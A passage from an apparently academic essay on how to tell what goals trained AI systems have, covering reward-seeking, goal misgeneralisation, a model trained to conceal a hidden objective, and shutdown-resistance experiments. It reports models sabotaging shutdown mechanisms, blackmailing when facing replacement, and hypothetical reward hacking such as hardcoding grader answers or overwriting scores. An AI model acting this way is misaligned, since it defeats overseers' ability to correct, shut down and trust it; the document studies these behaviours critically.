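We can also apply the formula to the corridor, reduced to a single choice between left and right. In training, a system that always goes right scores 0.69 for both "get the coin" and "reach the marked cell". If we then put the coin at either end with equal probability, the same system gets it only half the time. Its score for the coin falls to 0, while its score for the marked cell stays at 0.69. So a high score for a goal is weak evidence that a system has that goal until we have varied the circumstances.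 MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence on circumstances as a limitation of the measure, and suggest that a system's true goals might be the ones that still predict its behaviour when circumstances change.

They also tested the measure in CliffWorld, a small computer game in which an agent tries to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge, the score for that goal fell even though the agent still played perfectly, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. The agent continued to score highly for the narrower goal of reaching the nearest goal square, so the goal with the highest score need not be the one the designers rewarded.

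One of their theorems bears on ultimate and instrumental desires. If a decision can affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system's score for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as its score for the final one. If Lincoln can affect his peace of mind only by getting the pigs out of the mud, he will score at least as high for saving pigs as for seeking peace of mind, even if peace of mind is all he wants. The pill gives him another way to get peace of mind, so the theorem no longer applies.

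MacDermott and colleagues define goals over outcomes and leave out the system's own actions, because otherwise every system that acts predictably would get a perfect score for the goal of doing what it does. For the same reason, they don't recommend scoring a language model on the text it produces.

### Whether a measure of goals can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, such a measure shows only how well a system fits the framework researchers have chosen to describe it.

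Some of their examples do not support this. They imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other. They conclude that the definition is too permissive, since any agent would count as pursuing whatever it cannot influence. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that 0 is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true, but the behaviours are equal because none of them is goal-directed.

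They then imagine that a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. They think the answer now depends on how we describe the situation. But if both moves lead to the same utility, the formula makes them equally likely at every β, and the score is again 0.

Their point about detail is better. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow, and it might want to eat it now or keep it for later. MacDermott and colleagues concede that their measure depends heavily on which outcomes we include. If nobody records colour, no score will show that the mouse was after yellow things.

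The scores depend on which goals observers choose to test, but that does not make them subjective. A train's speed depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, yet two people who measure it from the platform should get the same answer. Similarly, anyone who scores this mouse for this goal in this maze will get 0.19. If we replace the cheese with a yellow sponge and the mouse ignores it, the hypothesis about yellow things has failed, whatever framework we prefer.

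Rajcic and Søgaard also describe two mice competing for the same cheese. To predict one mouse, we have to know what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. The calculations grow so fast that they soon become impossible in practice. This is a serious problem for scoring real systems that deal with people and with each other, although a score could still have a definite value even if it is too hard to compute.

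Finally, they argue that looking inside a system would not reveal its goal either. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's raw numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network, since networks can do the same thing in many different ways.

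One failure is weak evidence for that conclusion. A different method of reading the networks might have worked, and anyone could have told the two groups apart by giving them something to sort. Xu and Rivera had more success using a language model's internal activity instead of its weights. They trained some copies of the model with feedback on every word and others with feedback on only one or ten words at a time. They regard the more limited feedback as more likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. A classifier could then distinguish these copies, even when they had been trained on a different set of mathematics problems. This shows that training leaves detectable traces, but we would need further evidence that the traces have anything to do with goals.

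Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply them only where they fit. This is easier to defend than their claim about objectivity. A researcher can say objectively that "get the coin" predicts a system better than "move right" in a given set of corridors, but she can't rule out a better description, because she has compared only the ones she thought of.

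### Consistent preferences in language models

Researchers have also looked for goals by asking language models what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave models many choices between two outcomes and looked for a utility function that fitted the answers. They report that language models have "coherent, emergent value systems" that do more than repeat the biases in their training.

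They used a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which allows for some inconsistency. Each outcome has an average utility μ, and its utility on a given occasion varies around that average with variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *x* has an average of 1, *y* has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. According to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which adopts the same approach, Mazeika and colleagues found that such utility functions fit larger models better than smaller ones.

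This is a real finding, because models could easily have failed the test. If a model chose at random between every pair of ten outcomes, its 45 answers would have about a one in ten million chance of forming a ranking without loops. Some of the preferences were also unintended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

Consistent answers do not show that models "suddenly develop coherent internal structures capable of goal-directed reasoning", although *Institutional AI* (2026) infers this from these results. A student who took Sen's examination could rank every woman in Shakespeare consistently without trying to marry any of them. A language model might likewise rank outcomes consistently because it has learned how people talk about them. Andreoni and Miller's subjects received the money they chose, whereas a model's choice to save one group of people over another has no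 effect on either group.

Inspecting a model gives us information we lack about people, but it does not settle what the model's goal is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that we can directly observe the computation that leads from a list of options to a choice. A language model gives each possible next word a score, and the paper treats differences between these scores as differences in utility. If a model chooses A over B with probability 0.8, for example, the difference is log 4, or about 1.39. But we could calculate this number for anything that chooses with known probabilities, including a weighted coin. The paper describes the choices as "fast and associative heuristics" rather than deliberate reasoning.

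If these preferences are goals, they should affect what a model does when it is not answering questions about preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this by giving models realistic tasks and offering them outcomes in return for good work. No model did better work on any task when offered an outcome it had ranked highly than when offered a low-ranked outcome or no outcome. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in a choice experiment are not evidence that those preferences motivate a model elsewhere.

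The result counts against treating the rankings as goals, but it has the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. A model might want the outcome but not believe the offer, or not connect the offer with the quality of its work. It might also have already been working as well as it could. Researchers could check this last possibility by telling the model to take more care. If the instruction improved its work and the offer did not, the model could have done better, but the offer did not motivate it to do so.

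## Whether a trained system seeks reward as hedonists say we seek pleasure

When people say that a system trained by reinforcement learning "wants reward", they could mean any of three claims:

1. Reward shaped the system, because a training procedure used scores to adjust it.
2. The system's behaviour scores well on the reward function.
3. The system chooses its actions because it expects them to bring reward.

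We attribute a goal to a trained system when we say that it acts because it expects reward. We don't when we say only that reward shaped it, which is a fact about its history, or that it scores well, which depends on a rule somebody else wrote.

The system in the corridor shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. While the coin was at the right-hand end, the system got a perfect score by moving right, which it could have done without expecting any points. Once the coin is on the left, the system scores nothing, though its training history is the same. If a programmer wrote "move right" by hand, the program would also score perfectly in the original corridor, although reward had never shaped it.

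*Two Types of Psychological Hedonism* (Garson, 2016) draws a similar distinction for people. According to what Garson calls inferential hedonism, a person wants other things only because she believes they will bring her pleasure. According to reinforcement hedonism, she can ultimately want anything, including someone else's welfare, but her ultimate desires last only because she associates them with pleasure. For example, a monk who never has sex might still want it all his life because imagining it pleases him. Garson rejects inferential hedonism and accepts reinforcement hedonism. He points out that Bentham's sentence about the two sovereign masters fits either.

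### What reward does in training

Suppose a system makes one choice, left or right, and a single adjustable number θ sets its probability of going right:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 it goes right half the time. A simple training procedure called REINFORCE changes θ after each attempt:

- if the system went right, add α × *R* × (1 − *p*)
- if it went left, subtract α × *R* × *p*

*R* is the reward and α controls the size of each change. Suppose the coin is on the right and worth one point, and α = 1. The first time the system gets the coin, θ rises from 0 to 0.5 and *p* rises to 0.62. The second time, θ rises to about 0.88 and *p* to 0.71. Going left earns no reward, so it leaves θ unchanged. After enough attempts, the system almost always goes right.

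Reward enters this procedure only as a multiplier. The system never receives it as information, and its only number is its tendency to go right. Nothing in the system represents reward, so it cannot be acting in expectation of reward. A network with billions of adjustable numbers might come to represent reward and pursue it, but we would need more evidence of this than the fact that it was trained with reward.

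### Whether reward is enough for intelligence

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about the location. Even a reward of one point for each round pebble collected might lead a system to study the tides, persuade people to help and eventually start a pebble-collecting company.

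The hypothesis is mainly about the abilities a system needs to score well in a complicated world. Silver and his colleagues also conjecture that a powerful system could learn these abilities by trial and error. They say that their hypothesis is neutral about the nature of the agent, so their phrase "singular goal" need not mean that the system aims at reward. The pebble collector could become just as clever by caring about pebbles rather than reward.

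TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and objected that its supporters only repeat that known solutions are consistent with it. Silver and his colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They grant that for any behaviour, some reward would induce it, but they make the stronger claim that a simple reward nobody designed to produce language or planning would produce them anyway.

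AlphaZero is some evidence for the hypothesis. In Go, it received a reward of +1 for winning, −1 for losing and nothing before the end, and it learned openings, tactics and endgames that earlier researchers had treated as separate problems. But Go is a narrow world. If an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles in a richer world never learned to talk, a defender could say that the world was not rich enough or the learning method not powerful enough. The hypothesis can be tested only if its supporters say in advance how rich the world and how powerful the method must be.

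In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) attacks another of their examples, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. They say it must develop social intelligence to encourage young children to make less mess. Glukhov answers that it could instead destroy the utensils, the pets and the children, and the kitchen would stay clean forever. So the robot need not develop social intelligence, though it would still need perception and planning. A designer could penalize the destruction, but Glukhov says a human would then be supplying intelligence that was supposed to come from the reward.

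Glukhov also considers entrepreneurs, who he thinks typically gain little or nothing from their innovations. We can still call them reward-maximisers if we count a sense of calling and personal fulfilment as part of their reward, but he objects that we can then no longer identify what they are maximising. Mill's theory has the same problem on the wide reading of "happiness". *Scalar reward is not enough*, another reply, disputes that a single number is enough and contrasts it with a reward that scores several objectives separately. Silver and his colleagues think one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

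### The argument that reward is not the target

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that systems trained by reward will mostly not seek it. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, whether or not it explicitly thinks about reward. If the task were eating pizza, for example, it would choose the reward without eating over eating without the reward. Lincoln would face the same kind of choice if someone offered him the pill.

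Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Turner expects that mostly computations about rubbish lead the robot to the bin, so the training strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn that the button controls its training. But thinking about the button played no part in its past successes, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", which sounds less like something one would want.

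The robot might think early on that putting rubbish away leads to reward, and training might then strengthen this thought. Turner responds by asking why a robot working in a blue room would not think that putting rubbish away leads to a blue wall. The comparison is not entirely fair, because reward goes with success in every task and the wall does so only in that room. Turner partly concedes this when he says that training on many tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward in all of them but thoughts about rubbish in only one.

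He is more convincing against the argument that training selects systems that get reward, so it must produce systems that want it. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet few people make leaving as many as possible their main aim. And if a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things, so selection alone cannot favour one of these aims over the others. This shows that training by reward does not have to produce reward-seekers, but it leaves open how often it does.

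Turner accepts that some people value reward for itself. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. Feinberg said nearly the opposite about his steak. Both are guessing about what people would choose, but Turner needs only the weaker claim that pleasure is not people's main aim.

### Systems that plan

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to procedures such as REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world. Other systems predict the outcome of each action, including its reward, and take the action with the highest predicted reward. Such a planner does choose actions because of the reward it predicts. If it learns that the coin has moved to the left, it can go left at once, whereas the system with only θ would need more training.

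Turner agrees that AIXI would take control of its own reward. AIXI is a theoretical agent that picks the action with the highest expected reward across all the worlds it might be in. But he doubts that training any real system leads towards something like it. Mathematicians have proved that some learning procedures reach the best policy for a reward function, but Turner points out that a real robot could not meet the conditions of these proofs, because a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

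His critics reply that a training procedure without a model can still produce a system that has one. For example, only one of two levers might give a reward, and which one does might change from time to time. A network trained while the left lever gives the reward, with no access to its past rewards, learns to pull left and keeps doing so after the change. But a network trained through many changes, with a record of its recent rewards as input, pulls the wrong lever a few times after the next change and then switches, even though nobody is adjusting its weights any more.

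This example shows that even if a training procedure does not plan, we cannot conclude that the system it trains does not seek reward. But it is not a clear case of reward-seeking, because the second network might be following a rule such as "after five failures, try the other lever", which responds to past rewards without predicting future ones.

Even a planner that predicts reward might never tamper with it. AlphaZero looks ahead for moves that lead to a win, but it predicts only positions on the board, so it cannot consider altering the record of who won. A planner that predicts more of the world could consider it, but might judge the plan by what it has learned to value so far and reject it, just as people can understand how heroin works without wanting any.

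### Other goals that fit the same training

More recent accounts treat reward-seeking as one hypothesis among several. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes six possibilities for the goals of an imagined future system that a company trains on a wide range of tasks. The goals might come from the company's written rules, from what the developers intended, or from a distorted version of either. The system might instead seek reward, or something that coincided with reward in training. For example, a system trained on thousands of video games might want to make score counters go up, and neglect its office work if someone put a counter on the screen. The sixth possibility covers everything else, such as goals the system picked up from a science fiction character.

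The main argument that a trained system will seek reward is that a system with any other aim will sometimes score lower than it could have, and training will then push it towards caring about its score. Kokotajlo replies that conflicts between reward and the other aim may be rare or absent in training, that training stops after a finite number of steps, and that most people are not obsessed with their own reinforcement.

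Kokotajlo put the chance that reward would feature prominently among the system's goals at 50 per cent, while his two colleagues said 5 and 20 per cent. These were guesses, and they differed by up to a factor of ten even though the three had discussed the same arguments. They also thought mixtures were likely. For example, a system might follow its written rules when they plainly apply and seek reward the rest of the time. This mixed hypothesis fits more results than pure reward-seeking, so anyone who proposes it should say before seeing the results when the rules plainly apply.

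Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in 2026, divides reward-seeking itself into rival hypotheses. A system might want the most reward in the whole episode, meaning the set of actions that share a score. Or each action might aim at its own *return*, the quantity that many training procedures use to strengthen an action:

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the system can have 4 points now or 6 at the next step. A system aiming for the most points overall would wait for the 6, while one aiming for the highest return would take the 4, because the later 6 counts for only 3. But language models usually get a single reward at the end. Without discounting, the return at every step equals that reward, so the two aims would produce identical behaviour throughout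 such training.

A third possibility is that the system wants to be the one the company keeps using. It would normally try to score well, but it would accept a lower score if that made the company more likely to keep it. Redwood Research argues that these aims, like reward-seeking, are plausible because each is a single simple goal that applies to every task. Evidence that a system cares about its score therefore does not show that the score is its ultimate aim.

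### The mathematician's pill

In an online forum exchange about learning by reward, one participant described a case much like Lincoln's pill. The participant suggested that a mathematician would probably refuse a drug that made her feel she had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem connected with prime numbers, and asked why she would refuse if people are partly reinforcement learners.

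Another replied that the brain has no built-in reward for proving the Riemann hypothesis, but it does reward satisfying curiosity and feeling liked or admired, and a proof would bring both. On this account, the mathematician would turn down a false memory of the proof because it would bring neither. She would also refuse a drug that produced only the good feeling, as most people refuse cocaine. But she would accept a pill that led to real insight into another important problem and real admiration for that insight, even if she never proved the hypothesis.

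We can compare this answer with two others by asking what she would do in each case:

| Offer | She wants the feeling of success | She wants insight and admiration | She wants this theorem proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug that gives only the feeling | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Another great discovery, if she abandons the hypothesis | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| A secret gift that ensures a proof after her death | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

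The forum's answer, which is the middle column, is not psychological hedonism. A mathematician who turns down the feeling because she wants insight and admiration has ultimate desires for something besides her own pleasure, even if past rewards explain why she has those desires.

The answer also rules out some choices. It would be false of a mathematician who gave up a greater discovery and more fame to keep working on this theorem, or who secretly paid for a proof that she would never see and nobody would connect with her. A defender might say she paid for the pleasure of thinking about the proof. We could test this by offering her the same pleasure for free, but without anyone producing the proof.

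The answer becomes harder to test when its defender adds conditions to it. Some mathematicians would presumably refuse to take public credit for a solution someone had secretly told them, even though it would bring them admiration. The forum's explanation was that many people are not motivated by admiration under false pretences. This is plausible, and we could test it on people outside mathematics. But if the defender adds a new condition after every refusal, "admiration" will come to mean whatever the mathematician wants.

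Another participant raised the case of a captured revolutionary who lets himself be tortured to death to keep a secret. The reply was that pain counts against keeping the secret, the drive to feel admired counts in favor, and he will do whatever seems most motivating. Unless we can estimate the strength of each motive before he decides, this explanation would fit just as well if he talked.

### How far the comparison with pleasure goes

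In both people and trained systems, an aim can outlast the rewards that produced it. A person's desires may fade once the rewards stop, and the extinction test checks whether they do. A system whose weights no longer change after training will keep its tendencies indefinitely, so the test can't show whether it had been seeking reward.

People can also stretch "reward" as they stretch "pleasure". It may mean the number in a log, the number the training procedure uses, or the approval of a grader. Redwood Research notes that a system seeking the number used in training would overwrite it if it could, even if its work failed every test and the log showed a low score. Kokotajlo adds that a system might do whatever *would* earn a high score if training were still going on. These are reasonable hypotheses with different predictions, but someone who switches between them whenever a prediction fails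 is protecting the theory from refutation, as some hedonists do.

The comparison fails when it comes to measurement. Batson could not remove people's consciences, but engineers can read the reward from a file, set it to zero or attach it to the opposite behaviour. Garson allows that reinforcement hedonism would face a problem if dopamine caused both pleasure and the strengthening of desires, without the pleasure itself strengthening them. Engineers have no such doubt about what reward does in training, because they wrote the procedure by which *R* changes θ.

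We also need not suppose that reward feels good to the system. In the calculation above, reward is a multiplier, and even a planner that predicts its reward may be predicting only a number. So the dispute over what "pleasure" means, which complicated Sidgwick's readings of Mill, need not arise.

Garson reports that there seem to be no well-documented cases of a person strongly wanting something while believing it will bring no pleasure. Hedonists can therefore still claim that people never want anything without expecting to enjoy it. The matching claim that trained systems never pursue anything without expecting reward is false, because the system with one adjustable number learns to go right without expecting anything.

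### What a reward-seeker would do differently

Reward-seeking makes definite predictions about a system that understands how its work is scored:

- When the reward and the apparent task come apart and the system can tell, it goes after the reward. If it knows that a grader checks only three examples, it writes in those three answers, even for a user who has asked for a program that works in general.
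- Its behaviour changes when only its beliefs about the grader change. It does not need new rewards to teach it the new behaviour.
- Given real control over its own score, it sets the score to the maximum and neglects the task.
- If it becomes convinced that nobody will score its work, it stops doing things that only the grader cared about.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) combines the first two predictions. Its method trains a language model on invented documents that change what the model believes the grader rewards, and makes the grader's preferences conflict with what users or developers want. The conflict has to be explicit, because otherwise a model might follow the grader's preferences as evidence of what its developers want. Versions of OpenAI's o3 model from partway through training often followed the grader's preferences despite the conflict.

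One way to test the third prediction is what Redwood Research calls an "honest test". Developers give the system full control of its training inside an isolated computer and truthfully tell it so. A system that cares only about its current reward should give itself the maximum, even if the developers will then decide not to use it. But a system that doesn't take the reward may just not believe the developers, and training it to behave well in such tests might teach it to disbelieve them more.

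The prediction about unscored work is the weakest of the four. Redwood Research admits that it is unclear what a reward-seeker would do when reward is not part of how it understands its situation. It might carry on as usual in case it is still in training. Carrying on would then not be evidence for reward-seeking, because a system that cared about the task would do the same.

A system that writes in the three answers may also be following a habit that earned reward in the past, without thinking about reward now. We could tell it, truthfully, that the grader no longer gives marks for answers written this way. If it believes us and wants reward, it should stop on the next task, while a habit would probably continue until further training removed it.

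## Experiments that test which goal a trained system has

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many different levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Like the system in the corridor, these agents could score well either by going for the coin or by moving right. The researchers then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place.

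The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Their skills carried over to the new levels, but they behaved as if they had learned a different goal from the one their designers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so counting coins can be misleading. Langosco and colleagues allowed for this by working out how often an agent would hit a coin it could not see. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. It didn't seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

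The agents might also have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or turned back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right.

### Whether the agent failed to recognise the coin

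A defender of the coin hypothesis can say that the agent wanted the coin but could recognise it only beside a wall. Its failure would then come from a missing skill rather than a wrong goal. Armstrong and Mindermann described this ambiguity between the two explanations.

More varied training does not show why the original agent ran past the coin, because it produces a different agent. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels made agents much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that agents could learn to get coins anywhere in a level if the coin's position varied within the rightmost fifth during training. The extra variety might have given these agents a different goal, or it might have taught them to spot coins.

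Evidence from inside the original agent is more helpful. The agent had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward was still to come and helped to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images of the game, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no clear difference anywhere. If the critic had assigned value to coins but failed to recognise them in unfamiliar places, a coin in its usual place by the wall should still have raised the estimate.

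However, relying on the critic alone would have been misleading. It gave its highest estimates just before the wall, which suggested that the goal was to reach the wall, but the actor ran through the wall and kept going. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so "the agent's goal" could refer to either.

### Keys, chests and Mill's miser

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes containing keys and locked chests. Each chest took one key to open, and only opening chests earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to collect the on-screen pictures of the keys it was already carrying.

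This looks like Mill's account of the miser, in which something that people first want as a means becomes an end. But a defender of the single-goal explanation can say that the agent still wanted keys only for opening chests, and acted as if every key would open a chest because every key always had. To refute this, we would have to get the agent to register that the spare keys were useless and see whether it stopped collecting them. The maze experiment did not do this, so it shows only that "open as many chests as possible" is a poor guide to what the agent will do when keys are plentiful.

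In a further test to separate colour from shape, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Colour evidently mattered more to it than shape, but this doesn't show that it was only ever seeking something yellow, since it might still have preferred a yellow line to either object.

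All these tests assume that the agent has some goal. Langosco and colleagues checked this assumption in a small grid by calculating, from an agent's path, how likely it was that the agent was trying to reach some square rather than following a fixed rule with no target. The probability that it was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for an agent that went to where its target used to be, but 0.0674 for one that got stuck because its starting point had changed. They concede that such calculations soon become impossible in larger worlds, and that it is hard to decide beforehand how likely each goal is.

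### A goal that researchers planted

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a particular hidden objective so that, unlike in CoinRun, the goal would be known in advance and they could check other people's conclusions about it. Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, a program that scores answers in place of human judges. Marks and his colleagues trained their model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

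A team in this exercise could find out afterwards whether it had identified the goal correctly, which Lincoln's companion had no way to do. But even a correct answer doesn't show how much of the model's behavior the goal explains, because the model might have learned separate habits rather than a general aim of pleasing reward models.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, tested this on their own version of the model. They first trained it on invented documents describing about fifty biases in reward models. According to one document, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, even in dishes where it would be disgusting. They then trained the model to exploit 46 of the biases and held out the other five. A model that had learned 46 separate habits should not have changed on those five,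 whereas one that had learned to seek high scores from reward models should have exploited them too.

The result depended on the training method. When the researchers trained the model to favour high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, it exploited both the practised and the unpractised biases more. When they trained it only to imitate high-scoring answers, it exploited the practised biases more and the unpractised ones less. The researchers suggest that some of the imitation examples may have taught the model to leave unpractised biases alone, by showing answers that could have used one but did not. So an objective that fits what a model has practised may or may not predict what it does next.

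A defender of the habit explanation can also argue that the model had read documents describing all the biases and may have learned to do whatever they described, without aiming to please reward models. The replication included a harder test. The researchers gave the model news articles, one of which announced a new preference, such as a liking for bullet points. The article attributed the preference sometimes to reward models and sometimes to someone else, such as a mathematician. If the model aimed to please reward models in particular, it should have followed the preference more often when the article attributed it to them.

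In the replication, this made only a small difference, which could easily have been due to chance. In the earlier model, the gap grew by 11 percentage points during training. The supposed objective therefore predicted some behaviour the researchers had not trained, but it had only a weak influence on wholly new preferences. Sheshadri and colleagues say that the replication's model has "internalized" its objective, which seems too strong for this result.

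*AuditBench* tested attributions on a larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They had another AI system investigate each model and make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator used only ordinary conversation, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. Other tools raised or lowered this figure, and success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model.

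The investigator sometimes had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, one model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for flattery even though summaries of the model's conversations described it directly. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training of this kind can leave unusually clear traces in a model, so goals that nobody planted may be even harder to find.

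### Whether models resist shutdown to preserve themselves

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, it warned them that asking for the next problem would cause a shutdown. Palisade's paper *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the task.

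Some people saw this as evidence that models want to survive. Palisade's original post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, pointed instead to researchers' long-standing prediction that capable systems would learn to prevent their own shutdown in order to achieve whatever objectives people had given them. On this account, the models resist shutdown only so that they can finish the maths.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), the Google DeepMind interpretability team tried to test which of the two explanations was right. They used a similar set of maths problems and varied what they told Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model with a strong wish to survive should resist shutdown both when its instructions plainly put shutdown first and when it has already finished the problems. A model that wants to do what its user asked should comply in both cases.

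| Situation | Strong wish to survive | Wish to complete the user's task | Complied at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task, without advance warning | Resists | May resist | 7% |
| Instructions say to allow shutdown | Resists | Unclear which instruction comes first | 84% |
| Instructions put shutdown before everything else | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | Resists | Complies | 100% |
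| Shutdown comes after the task | Resists | Complies | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 1,000 trials. The team also ran the last three tests on two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, with 500 trials each, and both complied every time.

The team counted anything except immediately asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, even an attempt to save work first, so Gemini's 7 per cent compliance rate does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of trials. Palisade's measure counted only successful sabotage. The perfect scores are more impressive under the team's stricter measure.

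A strong wish to survive does not explain these results well. They still leave room for a weak one that clear instructions override, and the DeepMind team allow for this. If Gemini resisted in 0.3 per cent of cases under the clearest instructions, 1,000 trials would show no resistance only about 5 per cent of the time, so the experiment makes a much higher rate unlikely. But this applies only to the wording the team tested. Palisade also tried clearer instructions, which did not stop all resistance. When the DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording in their own experiment, it worked less well than the wording they had written. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* also reports the odd result that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it came in the system prompt (the developer's general instructions) than in the user's message.

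A defender can also doubt that Gemini took the threat seriously. Its written reasoning often suggested that the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle. When Gemini had no advance instruction to allow shutdown, the team found this idea in 33 per cent of the trials in which it failed to comply. With the instruction, Gemini failed much less often, but the idea appeared in 89 per cent of those failures. This weakens both the original evidence for self-preservation and the evidence against it. A model that thinks it is solving a puzzle may disable a shutdown script without wanting to survive, and even a model that wants to survive has no reason to resist a threat it doesn't believe.

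In a later online discussion, one of the researchers behind the original experiments agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks, and not from an overall motive to survive. The remaining dispute was about how much this matters. A critic of the DeepMind post argued that people should worry about a system resisting shutdown as a means to finishing a task, because almost any task is easier to finish if the system is still running. A system that worked this out for each task separately would resist just as reliably as one that had survival as a goal in itself.

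The reply was that it matters for control whether a model resists shutdown only to finish its task or because it ultimately wants to survive. In the first case, people who can set the model's task can also tell it that shutdown always comes first. A model with an ultimate desire to survive might not follow that instruction. The critic answered that developers would have to anticipate each kind of unwanted behaviour and explicitly forbid it. Researchers could test this by giving models a general instruction to respect the user's intentions and seeing whether they allow a shutdown that the instruction does not mention.

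Another reader of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* raised a harder case. In an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, most models still used blackmail when they faced replacement, even though they had no explicit goal and the new model would have the same priorities. Unfinished maths could not explain this behaviour, because there was none. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be bad for it, or doubted what they had read about the new model. Anthropic suspected a mixture of motives. To separate them, we could give the model convincing evidence that its replacement would serve the company better. A model that cared only about the company should then accept the change.

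### Habit, strategy and role-play

Even when a model misleads people, we may not be able to tell whether it is trying to. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. Applying this label requires knowing what a system believes and what its goal is. They think this is difficult at best for current language models, and that in the worst case there may be no definite answer.

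One example is a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to make its owner believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. To find out, we can watch what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, habit is the better explanation.

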